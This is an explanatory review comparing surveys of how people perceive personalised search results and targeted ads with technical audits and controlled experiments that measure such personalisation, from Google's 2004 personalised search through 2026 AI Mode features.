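# User-Perception Studies of Personalised Search and Advertising, Compared with Technical Audits

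## How search results and ads are personalised, and what users and auditors can see

Personalisation means changing what a system shows someone because of information about that person, beyond the query they typed or the page they visited. For example, a search engine may reorder results to suit a user's past searches, and an advertising company may pick an ad to suit a user's browsing. Researchers have two main ways to study how much of this happens. A perception study is a survey, interview or rating task that records what users notice, believe or feel about a system. A technical audit is an outside test in which researchers record a system's outputs under known conditions and compare them. The two often give different answers, partly because users and auditors see different things.

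### Why one query gives two people different pages

Two people who type the same words into Google on the same morning can get different results because of timing. Google says in its 2026 help pages that time is possibly one of the biggest reasons for such differences. It adds new web content soon after publication, so searches a few minutes apart can differ. Changes to its ranking system also take time to reach all its data centres, so the results depend on which data centre handles the search.

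The colleagues may also be in different A/B tests, experiments in which a company shows different groups of users different versions of a page to see which works better. *Making search yours* (2011), from Microsoft's Bing team, described a "raft of experiments" then running on Bing's users. The same year, Karen Blakeman, who trained people in search technique, listed such experiments among the causes of differing results and warned that trainers could no longer assume a student's screen would match theirs. Index updates and random assignment to a test group don't depend on who is searching, so they aren't personalisation, though they look just like it on the screen.

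Every definition of personalisation includes the use of past activity, whether tied to a login or to a browser, but definitions differ on whether to include location, language, device and the previous query. Google has long treated these as separate from personalisation. In Google's *Some thoughts on personalization* (2011), Amit Singhal, then a senior engineer there, called personalisation "a narrow class of context", "the context of you", which covers a user's interests, habits and the people they know. He classed the user's location and previous search as ordinary context. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results*, last updated in March 2025, instead groups search history, location, language and device characteristics together as information specific to an individual user.

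Under the definition given at the start, using a person's location counts as personalisation if the engine reads it from a phone or an internet address and the user did not type it. The same applies to a language setting or device type. If a person in Leeds searches for "pizza" and gets Leeds restaurants, the page is therefore personalised under this broad definition but not under Google's. Researchers who ask people whether their results are personalised can't score the answers as right or wrong unless the survey specifies a definition.

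### From a slider to a cookie

Google (2004) announced its first version of personalised search, Personalized Web Search, in a press release of 29 March. It was available on Google Labs, the company's site for experimental products. Users picked their interests from a list and used a slider to set how strongly those interests changed the results, so they knew personalisation was on. A music enthusiast who searched for "bass" got different sites from someone who liked the outdoors.

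The 2005 version personalised results using the past searches and clicks of people signed in to a Google account. Marissa Mayer, then Google's director of consumer products, said in Internet News' *With Google, It's Personal* that the improvement "does build over time". On 4 December 2009, Google extended personalised results to people who had not signed in. eWeek's *Google opens personalized results to all* reported that Google kept up to 180 days of queries and clicks, linked to the browser by a cookie (a small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser). Users who did not want personalised results now had to opt out, because signing out no longer guaranteed an unpersonalised page.

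Around 2010 the internet activist Eli Pariser coined the term "filter bubble" to describe his fear that personalised search engines and feeds would show people mostly what suited their existing views, without their knowing what had been left out. In a 2011 talk he described asking friends to search Google for "Egypt". One friend's first page prominently linked to pages about that year's revolution, while another's had no such links. The journalist Jacob Weisberg ran a similar test with five associates of differing politics and four political queries. He got nearly identical pages and called the worry overblown.

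Neither Pariser's nor Weisberg's comparison was an audit. Pariser's two pages differed, but he could not say why because he had not controlled for place, time or Google's own experiments. Weisberg's result is slightly stronger, since matching pages leave no difference to explain, but it covers only five people and four queries. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Personalized Search Results Is "Very Light"* (2018) carried a statement by Google spokesman Danny Sullivan, who wrote that "personalization of results is very light" and that location and language mattered far more.

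### What the companies describe in 2026

That statement was about ranked links. Google now also writes answers in AI Overviews (summaries above the links) and AI Mode (conversational search), and it personalises them too.

For signed-in users, the Personalized Recommendations setting controls most of this personalisation. According to Google's *Manage Personalized Recommendations in Search services*, it lets Google use age, gender, home and work addresses, saved items, activity across Google's sites and apps, and data from linked outside services. Someone who often searches for tennis may see tennis-related results higher up, or an AI-written explanation of physics that uses a tennis example. When the setting is off, Google still uses current location, language, device and recent searches.

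A note at the bottom of Google's results page indicates whether "Results are personalized", and a "Try without" link shows results for the same query without personalisation. Google says the two versions sometimes look the same because personalisation had little to change. These features help curious users, but the note follows Google's narrow definition of personalisation, so a page can be labelled "not personalized" even when the user's location has substantially changed the results. The help pages give no figure for how often personalisation changes anything.

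AI Mode can draw on more of a user's personal data. In January 2026 Google introduced Personal Intelligence, which let paying US subscribers connect Gmail and Google Photos to AI Mode. Google's *Personal Intelligence in AI Mode in Search* describes an employee who was looking for sneakers, got a suggestion for a new style from a brand he had just bought, and bought the pair immediately. Google announced a wider US rollout in March in *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* (2026). On 23 November Stein (2026) announced the addition of Google Wallet in *A more tailored Google Search that's uniquely yours*, with Drive and the Gemini chatbot to follow. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Wants You To Connect More Apps To Search*, quotes the post as promising context "from your spending, documents, and chats". All of these connections are opt-in.

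The November changes also make Google's distinction between context and personalisation less clear. *Google Search AI Mode adds Wallet Personal Intelligence* (Schenck, 2026) reports that AI Overviews and AI Mode will take more account of recent searches. Google's help pages still class recent searches as context, but Google presents the resulting answers as "more personally relevant", according to the summary in Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026). The same summary describes a planned "Personalization" icon that will show users what context AI Mode used to tailor an answer. Users will be able to correct AI Mode, for instance by telling it that they are no longer vegetarian.

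In October 2026 Google changed its privacy policy so that insights from connected Gmail, Photos and Drive accounts can shape the ads in AI Mode, according to *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode Ads* (Osmundson, 2026).

In a shorter account, Microsoft says Bing uses each user's search history, location, language and device to improve relevance, and also uses search history to suggest searches as people type. Bing sometimes puts AI-written summaries above its results, but Microsoft's paragraph on personal data covers Bing in general and has no separate rule for these summaries. With each search, Microsoft records the search terms, the IP address and location, cookie identifiers, the time and the browser's configuration.

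### How a shoe ad reaches a reader

More parties are involved in choosing who sees an ad than who sees a search result. The advertiser first decides who is eligible to see the ad, such as everyone in a country, women over 30, or people who have visited its shop. This is called targeting. When an eligible person opens a page, the platform runs an auction among the ads competing for the space. On the large platforms, the highest bid does not always win, because the platform also considers its prediction of how the person will respond. The platform's choice of which eligible people see an ad is called ad delivery.

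Suppose a woman is reading an article about training for a first marathon, and an ad for running shoes appears beside it. The ad could have got there in several ways.

- By contextual targeting, which chooses an ad by the page on which it appears. The article is about running, and every reader might get the same ad.
- By behavioural targeting, which chooses an ad by interests inferred from a person's past activity. She has been reading about running for weeks on other sites.
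- By retargeting, which shows an ad for a site or product the person has already visited. She looked at these shoes on Tuesday and didn't buy them.
- By an untargeted campaign. The shoe company paid to reach anyone in the country.

*Online Behavioral Advertising* (Boerman, Kruikemeier and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2017), a review of research available by September 2016, gives the example of two people who open the same website at the same moment. One sees car ads, while the other, who has been visiting furniture sites, sees furniture ads. The review defines behavioural advertising as any ad aimed at individuals by monitoring what they do online, which includes retargeting. Studies that use the broad term may therefore be counting retargeting together with other behavioural ads.

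An ad can be personalised even if the advertiser targeted nobody. In the untargeted campaign, the platform may have shown the ad to this reader and not to her neighbour because it predicted that she would click. If that prediction used her past behaviour, the ad was personalised, and the shoe company may not know.

### What each side is missing

Users see only their own page of results and ads. To know whether an ad was meant for them, they would need to see the page someone else would have got in their place. Instead, they rely on what they know about their own lives, such as having recently looked at a pair of shoes or mentioned them to a friend. Perceived personalisation is the belief a user forms from this knowledge that a system chose a result or ad for them.

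Auditors can compare what a page shows to users with different histories, often by creating synthetic accounts whose profiles and histories they control. They might use one account to read articles about running for several weeks, leave a second blank, then visit the same marathon page with both and compare the ads. If a difference remains after they control for other causes of variation, including differences that appear even between identical accounts, they have measured personalisation. They cannot learn from these accounts whether a real reader would notice the ad or mind it. They also usually cannot see the advertiser's targeting criteria, and the company does not normally disclose the ground truth, meaning the actual reason the system showed an item, so they infer the reason for a difference from its pattern.

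The research literature has tended to keep the two kinds of evidence apart. Bandy (2021), in *Problematic Machine Behavior*, reviewed 62 audits of public algorithms, 25 of them on search and 12 on advertising. At the last stage of selection he set aside nine papers about how people experience or perceive algorithms, because they studied "human behavior, not machine behavior". On the advertising side, Boerman and colleagues list the level of personalisation among the things an advertiser controls and perceived personalisation among the things that belong to the consumer. The two can vary independently, which gives four combinations:

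| | She believes the ad was chosen for her | She does not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| **Personalised** | A retargeted ad shows the shoes she looked at on Tuesday, and she recognises them. | The platform picked her because of her browsing, and she takes it for an ordinary shoe ad. |
| **Not personalised** | Every reader of the article gets the ad, but she was talking about shoes at lunch. | Every reader gets the ad, and she assumes as much. |

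A perception study alone measures how many ads people believed were personalised, and an audit alone estimates how many actually were. Even when the two totals match, they don't show how often people were right about individual ads. Suppose 60 of 100 ads were personalised, and the people who saw them believed that 60 were. The two sets of 60 could be identical, making every belief correct, or overlap in only 20 ads, making 80 of the 100 beliefs wrong. To measure accuracy, researchers need both the belief and the evidence for the same ad.

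Users can correctly judge whether an ad was personalised and still misunderstand how it was done. A woman who sees an ad for shoes she recognises may think the shop bought her search history, when it had only placed a cookie in her browser.

### Two jobs for crowdworkers

Perception studies and audits both often recruit crowdworkers, people whom researchers find and pay through an online task platform such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk or Prolific. In a perception study, crowdworkers answer questions about whether they noticed an ad, whether they think Google tailors their results, and how that makes them feel. In an audit, they supply data, for example by running a fixed list of queries from their own accounts or installing a browser extension that records the ads they see. Bandy classes this as a crowdsourced audit, as distinct from one that uses "sock puppets", programs that impersonate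 users.

The phrase "a study of 300 Mechanical Turk workers" can describe two kinds of evidence. Researchers may collect the workers' opinions as data, or they may use the workers' accounts, which have years of real history that a synthetic account cannot easily imitate. In the second case, they may never ask for the workers' opinions. Data donation is similar to this second use. Users give researchers records of their own activity or of what a platform showed them, with or without pay.

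Crowdwork platforms also differ from representative panels. Anyone eligible can sign up to a crowdwork platform and choose from the available tasks. Panel companies try to mirror a population, and they weight the answers to correct for people who didn't reply. In stricter designs, they select people at random, for example from a list of addresses. Some crowdwork platforms can match a sample to census proportions for traits such as age and sex, but the people in it are still volunteers.

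How much a study needs a representative sample depends on what it is meant to show. Estimating the share of adults who dislike targeted ads requires a sample that resembles adults in general. An audit meant only to show that account history can change a results page can do so with a handful of well-controlled accounts. If the audit also estimates how much personalisation the typical user gets, it needs a representative sample as much as a survey does.

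## Opinion surveys on personalised search and targeted ads

Surveys about personalisation ask whether people know it happens, how much of it they think they see, and whether they approve. These are separate questions, since someone can know that Google tailors results, doubt that it has ever tailored theirs, and still dislike the idea.

### Whether people know it happens

In a US survey in March 2008, 71% of respondents knew that companies tracked browsing to target ads, according to Daily Research News Online's *Consumers Worried by Online Tracking* (2008). The research firm TNS ran the survey with TRUSTe, a company that awarded privacy seals to websites. The respondents had volunteered for online research, so they may have known more than the general public.

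People who know about tracking in general can still be unaware of a particular practice. MarTech's *Microsoft Attacks Gmail Over Privacy In Latest “Scroogled” Campaign* describes a poll of about 1,000 US adults that Microsoft commissioned in February 2013. Gmail was scanning messages to target ads at the time, but 70% of respondents did not believe, or did not know, that any major email provider did this.

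Knowledge of personalised search was patchy too. In late 2019 researchers surveyed about 1,000 people online in each of Germany, Great Britain and the United States, with quotas for age, gender and education. They defined AI as self-learning programs that analyse personal data to customise what people see online, then asked where companies used it. In Germany, 59% of respondents recognised that companies used it to rank search results, compared with 52% in Great Britain and 48% in the United States. The survey also included decoys such as Wikipedia and a local restaurant's website. A clear majority correctly identified these as having little or no personalisation, so it is less likely that people were just ticking everything.

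Researchers can mark these answers right or wrong because they concern a whole system, and there is public information about it. Answers about the law are even easier to mark. In *Americans Reject Tailored Advertising and Three Activities That Enable It*, Turow, King and colleagues (2009) gave respondents five true-or-false statements about online privacy law, all of them false. Respondents got an average of 1.5 right. For instance, 62% thought that a website with a privacy policy could not share their information without permission.

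The advertising industry has tried to inform people through a small icon on behavioural ads, but this hasn't worked very well. In one study that Boerman and colleagues review, only a quarter of respondents remembered seeing such an icon. In the 2012 interview study *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy*, many of the 48 participants knew that ads were tailored in some way but didn't recognise the icons.

### How much of it people think they see

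In January and February 2012, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, surveyed 2,253 adults by landline and mobile phone. *Search Engine Use 2012* (Purcell, Brenner and Rainie, 2012) reports that 59% of the 1,729 internet users among them said they had noticed ads related to "things you have recently searched for or sites you have recently visited". Interviewers had explained targeted advertising just before asking, which may have reminded some respondents of ads they had seen.

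In Pew's survey, 73% of college graduates had noticed targeted ads, compared with 44% of people whose education ended with high school. Graduates may have been better at recognising targeting. They also used search engines more often, so they may have given advertisers more data for targeting. Pew did not record which ads people received, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

For search, Pew asked people how they would feel if a search engine personalised their results, although Google had been doing this by default for more than two years. It didn't ask whether they thought their own results were personalised.

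In November 2024, the polling company Ipsos telephoned 25,653 adults across the EU for the European Commission. It published a selection of the results in October 2025 as *The Digital Fairness Act*, for the debate on a planned EU consumer law. Ipsos asked online shoppers how often they saw prices that differed from those a friend or relative got for the same search at the same time. Among 18-to-34-year-olds, 48% said at least sometimes, compared with 33% of those aged 65 and over.

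Few shoppers are likely to have compared their prices with someone else's at the same moment. Many were probably reporting a suspicion or remembering a price that had changed between visits, so the 48% figure can't be used to estimate how often shops personalise prices.

The same limit applies to every survey in this section. None of them checks a respondent's belief against what that respondent was served.

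### Whether people approve

Pew's two figures on personalised search, 65% and 73%, are often quoted together, but they come from different people. Pew split its search users into two groups and asked both how they would feel if a search engine kept track of their searches and used them to personalise future results. The groups heard different answers to choose from:

- In a group of 812, 65% said it would be a bad thing because it "may limit the information you get online". Another 29% said it would be a good thing because the results would be more relevant.
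- In a group of 802, 73% said they would not be OK with it because it was an invasion of privacy. Another 23% said they would be OK with it, even if it meant the search engine gathered information about them.

Each answer included a reason. Someone in the first group who objected only on privacy grounds had to pick "bad" and accept a reason they might not share, unless they told the interviewer that neither answer fitted. The 65% therefore doesn't measure the share of Americans who feared a filter bubble. The split does show that a new reason and slightly different phrasing can move the result by eight points. The margin of error was about four points for each group, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

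Most of Pew's respondents were also happy with their search engines. In the first group, 52% said results had become more relevant over time, and only 7% said they had become less relevant. Search Engine Land's *Pew Report* went further in 2012, arguing that people react worse to the idea of personalisation than to personalisation itself. Most users had not objected to it or made an effort to switch it off, and the article attributed their dislike to not understanding the benefits.

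Continued use of Google is weak evidence of approval, though some users may approve. Only 38% of internet users in Pew's survey knew of any way to limit what websites collected about them. Turow and colleagues found no relationship between how much people knew about privacy law and whether they wanted tailored ads. This is an indirect test, since someone can know the law and not know what personalisation does for their results.

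Pew asked all internet users a single question about targeted advertising. Of these, 68% said they were not OK with it because they disliked having their behaviour tracked and analysed, while 28% said they were OK with it because it showed them things they were interested in. These answer options also combined an opinion with a reason.

### How added information moves the answer

The 2009 survey by Turow and colleagues is the most useful for seeing how extra detail affects people's answers. Interviewers telephoned 1,000 adult internet users in the United States and asked whether they wanted websites "to show you ads that are tailored to your interests", then asked the same about discounts and news. Anyone who did not say no to tailoring then heard three ways a company might do it, and said whether each would be OK.

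The first column below gives the share of respondents who refused at the start. Each other column also includes those who objected after hearing about that kind of tracking.

| | Did not want it | Tracking on the site being visited | Tracking on other websites | Tracking offline, such as in stores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ads** | 66% | 73% | 84% | 86% |
| **Discounts** | 49% | 62% | 78% | 78% |
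| **News** | 57% | 71% | 83% | 85% |

With this design the refusal totals could only rise, because the interviewers did not ask people who had already refused again and kept all of them in the count. The totals also mix opposition with indifference, since someone who doesn't want tailored ads may still not mind getting them.

Among the 34% of respondents who had not refused tailored ads, more than half (18 of the 34 percentage points) objected when they heard that the ads would draw on their visits to other websites. Only about a fifth (7 points) objected when told that the ads would draw on tracking on the site they were visiting.

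Two separate results from this survey are 87%. One is the share of respondents who objected to tracking on other websites, excluding "don't know" answers. The other is the share who would not let advertisers track them anonymously online in exchange for free content (68% "definitely" and 19% "probably" would not).

The second 87% figure looks very odd beside TRUSTe's results from the same period. About 57% of TRUSTe's respondents agreed with the statement "I am comfortable with advertisers using my browsing history to serve me relevant ads", provided the information could not be tied to their name or other personal details. In the survey by Turow and colleagues, only 12% said they would definitely or probably allow anonymous tracking.

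The two questions describe roughly the same practice, but one says "relevant ads" and the other says advertisers will "follow you". TRUSTe also asked people to agree with a favourable statement, which some respondents will do out of politeness or haste. It surveyed online volunteers, whereas Turow and colleagues dialled random phone numbers. Nobody varied these features one at a time, so how much each contributes to the 45-point gap is unknown.

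The three-country survey from 2019 found a similar split within individuals' views. 63% of Germans, 60% of Britons and 71% of Americans found it acceptable for websites to use data about their past activity to personalise search results. Yet 63% of Germans, 58% of Britons and 53% of Americans found it unacceptable for companies to record and use their browsing and search history. In each country, between 64% and 75% of respondents rated personalised services as more acceptable, on average, than both the data and the personal information used for them.

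People may have been thinking about the benefit in one question and the intrusion in the other, and meant both answers. This seems more likely than the explanation that they don't realise personalised services need personal data, because the question about services had already mentioned data about their past activity.

The figure of 71% of Americans in 2019 isn't comparable with the 65% who called personalised search a bad thing in Pew's 2012 survey, because the later survey used a four-point scale with no reasons attached and an online sample aged 18 to 65. American opinion may have changed between the surveys, but the two results don't establish that.

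Interviews help address the worry that survey questions prompt the objections they record. Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor interviewed 14 people who had answered an advertisement for a university study of internet advertising. According to the abstract, reproduced by the privacy news site PogoWasRight, participants did not know the study concerned privacy and raised the subject on their own. The sample is too small to estimate how common the concern is, but it shows that some people raise it without a prompt. In a larger 2010 study by McDonald, over 60% of more than 300 participants saw behavioural advertising as "invasive", according to *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements*, a 2011 report.

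Participants in *Smart, Useful, Scary, Creepy* found behavioural ads both useful and invasive. People with such mixed views have to choose between them when answering a yes-or-no question, and the wording may well determine which one they express.

### Surveys by companies with a stake

Some company surveys produce results that don't suit the advertising industry. In an online survey by the privacy researcher Alan Westin's consultancy and the pollster Harris Interactive, 59% of respondents were uncomfortable with sites like Google and Yahoo using their online activity to tailor ads or content. The question began with a reminder that ads pay for free search and email. Turow and colleagues date the survey to 2009, but *Americans Uncomfortable with Behavioral Advertising* (Mark, 2008) reported it in April 2008.

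Westin's 59% is close to the 66% in the academic survey, but the two surveys then gave people different information. Turow and colleagues described the tracking, and opposition rose. Westin asked people to assume that websites had adopted four privacy and security policies, including a choice over tailoring and a promise not to share names or addresses. Discomfort then fell below half in every age group except those aged 63 and over. Both results can be correct because people were reacting to different versions of the practice, and Westin's version included safeguards that websites did not necessarily have.

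Sponsors can also overinterpret survey results. TRUSTe asked whether people would choose to see ads only from stores and brands they knew and trusted, and took the answers as evidence that people wanted more relevant advertising. But people can trust a store without being interested in the products it advertises.

In another company survey, PreferenceCentral, which sold tools for managing ad preferences, asked US internet users to choose between paying for content, getting it free with targeted ads, and getting limited free content with untargeted ads. Social Media Today's *Growing confusion about behavioral ad targeting* reports that 58% chose targeted ads. The survey can't show how many would prefer targeted ads if the content were the same, because the option with untargeted ads offered less content. Asking about a trade-off is still fair, since somebody has to pay for websites.

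Turow's survey drew the opposite complaint, that it never asked people whether they would rather pay. In ClickZ's *Two Thirds of U.S. Users Oppose Behaviorally Targeted Ads*, Turow replied that the survey was meant to show consumer attitudes, and that the economics were a separate debate. The survey's question on anonymous tracking did mention free content, but not what people would lose if they refused.

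Sponsors can also benefit from findings that people dislike targeted ads. Microsoft used its 2013 email poll in a campaign against Gmail, a competitor. The academics weren't neutral about policy either. The Rose Foundation for Communities and the Environment and the Annenberg School for Communication funded the 2009 survey, and its report argued for a right to reject behavioural targeting. The academic surveys are still easier to assess, because Pew and Turow's team published their sampling methods, response rates and question wording. The response rates were low, at about 11% for Pew and 18% to 22% for Turow and colleagues. Weighting can correct for age or education, but it can't fully correct for the fact that people who dislike giving out information may also refuse to answer surveys.

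### Surveys since 2024

Dislike of targeted ads was still common in 2025. YouGov's *How Americans feel about personalized advertising in 2025* (2025) found that 54% of Americans said ads personalised from their online behaviour creeped them out, according to Marketing Dive's summary, *54% of Americans are creeped out by personalized advertising* (2025). Americans were the least comfortable of the 17 markets surveyed, followed by the British and the French. People in Hong Kong, India and the United Arab Emirates were the most comfortable. Pew's earlier figure of 68% counted people who were "not OK" with targeting, not those who were "creeped out" by it, so the lower YouGov figure doesn't show that Americans have warmed to targeting.

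In the Ipsos survey, the 19,871 people who had bought something online in the past year heard a list of digital practices and picked any that concerned them:

- 71% picked the collection of personal data without their consent or awareness.
- 67% picked excessive advertising on websites and apps.
- 63% picked the fact that ads personalised from their online behaviour are unavoidable.
- 50% picked personalised advertising that limits their choice and access to special offers.

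Only 6% had no concerns, but the list contained only concerns, and people could choose as many as they liked. The 63% can therefore include people who enjoy personalised ads but would like to be able to turn them off. Age made little difference, with 60% of those aged 18 to 34 and 59% of those 65 and over choosing unavoidable personalised ads. In the 2009 US survey, by contrast, refusal of tailored ads rose from 55% among the youngest adults to 82% among the oldest.

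The YouGov and Ipsos surveys came before Google began connecting Gmail and Photos to AI Mode in January 2026. Respondents were judging an older kind of personalisation, so their answers may not apply to a search engine that uses their email.

For *Does Ad-Free Mean Less Data Collection?*, Mousavi, Zannettou and colleagues (2026) surveyed 255 people on Prolific about social media subscriptions that remove ads. While 69% said platforms should collect less data from paying subscribers, only 17% expected them to.

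To see what the platforms do, two of the researchers also opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook and X, paid for a month without ads, and requested copies of their data before, during and after that month. Instagram dropped four of its seven files used only for advertising, Facebook dropped five of twelve, and X dropped none of six. All three platforms kept or collected some advertising data during the paid month. The pessimists on Prolific were therefore right about X's files, but Instagram and Facebook dropped some of theirs. The comparison doesn't check individual beliefs, because the files came from the researchers' accounts and not from those of the 255 people who answered the questions.

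## Experiments in which researchers controlled the results or ads

A researcher who wrote an ad, or copied it from another person's browser, can compare what a participant noticed, felt or guessed with known facts about the ad, which a pollster cannot do.

Researchers who build an ad from a participant's personal details know exactly which parts are personal and how they got there. If they instead take a real ad from one person and show it to another, they know who first received it but usually not why.

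### Ads that named the participant's partner

In *Taking Data Out of Context to Hyper-Personalize Ads* (2020), Hanson, Wei and colleagues secretly put people's own details into ads. They recruited 25 people through Craigslist, a classified-ads site, and 280 through Prolific, and told them the study was about the demographics and interests of Americans. A five-minute online questionnaire hid the important questions among others. Participants gave their first name and picked a kind of restaurant they might visit. To get the name of each participant's romantic partner, the researchers asked how good a coworker, a relative and the partner were with technology. The survey software estimated each person's town from their internet address.

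More than a week later, participants took a longer survey, the Craigslist group in person and the Prolific group online. As participants began the survey, the researchers sent them an ad for SUPEReats, a fictitious restaurant-booking service. They randomly assigned each person either a generic ad or one containing their name, their partner's name (or the fact that they were single), their preferred cuisine and their town. The in-person group received the ad as a text message, and the online group received either a text message or a banner.

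The researchers then asked everyone 43 increasingly sensitive questions, including ones about their phone's brand, their salary, their illnesses and their home address. Participants could answer "prefer not to say" to any question. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the deception and asked participants for their first reaction to the ad.

The main results cover the 177 online participants who had seen the ad and had not suspected that it was part of the study. In the personalised groups, 53% of those who got the banner and 44% of those who got the text said they had felt scared, shocked, creeped out or something similar. Nobody who got a generic ad said this. Participants answered in their own words, without being prompted with these feelings, but learning about the trick first may have affected their memories.

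People could see that the ad was personal but were bad at working out where the details had come from. They blamed Google, Facebook, Yelp, the food-delivery company GrubHub or their own visits to restaurant websites. Only one person connected the ad to surveys they had filled in on Prolific.

That count leaves out some people who may have guessed correctly, because the researchers excluded anyone who had been suspicious of the study. This hardly matters for the texts, since only two of the 45 online participants who saw a personalised text had been suspicious. It matters more for the banners, where 19 of the 62 people who saw a personalised one had been suspicious. People were about as suspicious of the generic banner (25 of 67), so they probably became suspicious because an ad appeared in a survey, not because of the details in it.

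The personalised ad had no significant effect on how many questions participants answered, although Hanson and colleagues had expected it to make people more guarded. On average, participants answered 37 of the 43 questions. Nearly all (98%) answered when asked who they had voted for in 2016, but only 15% gave their home address. Misunderstanding the ad may be part of the reason. People who thought Google had leaked their partner's name had no particular reason to distrust the survey, and 83% said they trusted the study because they had found it on Prolific.

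The main weakness is that an ad containing your partner's name is very easy to recognise as personalised. Most targeted ads look the same to everyone who gets them, so the experiment can't show how often people notice ordinary targeting. The sample may also have been unusually relaxed about privacy. The recruitment notice disclosed that the study would ask for identifying information, and Prolific showed the notice only to people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception.

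### Other people's ads

Researchers can test ordinary targeting by showing participants ads that the system originally delivered to somebody else. In *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022) recruited 487 Chrome users in the United States through Prolific. Each participant visited three websites, chosen at random from 129 that the researchers had found to carry behavioural ads, and copied the link from the first suitable ad for a physical product on each. After discarding unusable links, the researchers had 1,169 products, and they searched Google for a competitor to each.

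About a week later, participants rated up to nine products each: three from their own ads, three competing products and three from other participants' ads. The products appeared in random order and in the same format, with a picture, price, description and brand. Participants used seven-point scales to rate how relevant each product was, how likely they were to buy it, how good it seemed and whether the price was reasonable.

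People found the products from their own ads more relevant than those from other people's ads, but still not very relevant. Their average intention to buy was well below the midpoint of the scale for all three kinds of product. The competing products were about as relevant as the advertised ones, which suggests that a system would do nearly as well using only the type of product a person wanted. But the advertised products had more familiar brands, and participants expected them to be of higher quality.

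The researchers also compared prices for 609 products that several shops sold. The price in the ad was about 8% below the average on Google's first page of results, but about 8% above the cheapest price there. Sellers in the ads were more likely than sellers in the search results to have an F grade from the Better Business Bureau, a US organisation that rates businesses.

Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2024) presented the research again at a Federal Trade Commission conference, under the title *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare*. Jiang's *Discussion: "Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare"* summarises a second study with 493 participants and 2,370 products. Targeted ads again did better than other people's ads on relevance and intention to buy, but the advantage came from products participants said they had already searched for. Retargeting would produce this pattern,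 and if it explains most of the advantage, the ads were mainly reminding people of products they had already found themselves.

In the 2022 study, the researchers did not ask participants whether a product seemed chosen for them, so the study measures how well targeting worked rather than whether people perceived it. The researchers also didn't know why each ad had appeared. Some of a participant's "own" ads may have gone to everyone, which would make the difference from other people's ads look smaller. Privacy tools may have had the same effect, since 385 of the 487 participants used at least one, such as an ad blocker or an opt-out from tracking.

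### Swapping ads inside the browser

In *Sociotechnical Audits*, Lam, Pandit and colleagues (2023) replaced the ads on the pages people were visiting. They define a sociotechnical audit as one that tests both what a system delivers to different users and how users respond when researchers change what it delivers. To run one, they built Intervenr, a browser extension that records ads and can replace them.

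The researchers recruited through Prolific, where 5,600 people completed a short screening survey and 1,310 signed up. They selected 600, including every volunteer who did not identify as white, to get a racially mixed sample. The study paid $10 for each of three stages, and 244 people completed it.

In the first week, Intervenr recorded participants' ads without changing them. In the second, it replaced each ad it detected with one that a randomly assigned partner had received in the first week. The study collected more than 500,000 ads.

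At the end of each week, participants saw a collage of up to 40 ads from that week. They rated their interest in the ads and how well the ads represented them on scales where 4 was neutral. They also estimated how many of the ads they recognised. They then answered questions about up to 24 individual ads, some of which had never appeared on their screens.

| | Week one, own ads | Week two, partner's ads |
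|---|---|---|
| **Interest in the collage (1 to 7)** | 3.89 | 2.74 |
| **Feeling represented by the collage (1 to 7)** | 4.10 | 2.77 |
| **Estimated recognition of the collage (1 to 7)** | 3.27 | 2.46 |
| **Individual ads seen and correctly recognised** | 40.9% | 43.0% |
| **Individual ads not seen but "recognised" anyway** | 20.8% | 27.4% |

Participants clearly preferred their own ads, although their interest in them was only about neutral. The 244 participants clicked on 123 of roughly 315,000 ads, too few to add much evidence.

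Lam and colleagues did not ask participants whether they felt targeted, which is different from feeling represented by an ad. For example, a man with thick hair may feel targeted by an ad for a hair-loss treatment but not represented by it. He may also feel represented by a beer ad that every viewer gets.

The recognition results suggest that people may have noticed the swap. In week two, participants thought they recognised less of the collage, yet they recognised individual ads about as often as before. Lam and colleagues suggest that people may have noticed these weren't their usual kind of ads when they saw so many together. If so, people may find it easier to spot targeting in a whole set of ads than in a single ad.

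These results also give reason for caution about surveys that rely on memory, such as Pew's, in which respondents said they had noticed targeted ads. Participants failed to recognise more than half of the ads that had been on their screens, and said they remembered about a fifth of the ads that had not. Some of these seemingly false memories may have been accurate, since people could have seen the same ads on their phones.

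After a week of swapped ads, participants' interest in their partner's ads was 17% higher than before the swap, while interest in their own had barely changed. Lam and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent success of targeting may come from repetition, because people come to like what they see often. This is plausible but not well established, because the study had no comparison group that kept its own ads for both weeks and was too short to show whether the rise would continue.

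The swap also affected some groups more than others. Women's interest fell by 1.34 points and men's by 0.93. Black participants had the highest initial interest in their own ads, at 5.00, and it fell by 1.50 points. White participants' interest started at 3.70 and fell by 1.06. Only 30 participants were Black, so these figures are imprecise, but they suggest that some people would lose more than others if targeting ended.

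The experiment can't show how much of the drop in interest came from losing personalisation. Lam and colleagues use "targeting" for all the ads a person receives, including any that advertisers chose without using data about that person. Someone who reads a lot about running will get ads for running shoes through contextual targeting alone, and the swap removed those ads too. The drop shows that people prefer their usual ads to a stranger's, but not that advertisers need to track them. Intervenr worked only in desktop Chrome, so participants probably still saw their normal ads on their phones.

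### A results page with three links replaced

In *Users' Perception of Search Engine Biases and Satisfaction*, Han, Shah and Saelid (2021) altered search results to study bias, by which they meant that a page favours one subtopic or point of view. Participants' answers show how well people can describe a difference that the researchers created, but not whether people notice or like personalised results, because the researchers did not tailor any page to the person viewing it.

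Workers on Mechanical Turk completed 20 rounds each. In every round they had 30 seconds to compare two pages of results for the same query and choose one, and then they gave a reason. One page had Bing's real top ten results. For the other, the researchers' software sorted the top 100 results into two groups by topic, then replaced three of the top ten with lower-ranked results, normally from whichever group had fewer places. The replacements were among the first five results in half the rounds and among the last five in the other half.

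The analysis used 2,134 responses from 111 workers. The workers chose the real Bing page 53.3% of the time overall, 56.6% when the replacements were near the top of the page, and exactly 50% when the replacements were near the bottom. People seem to have paid more attention to the top of the page, as earlier research suggests.

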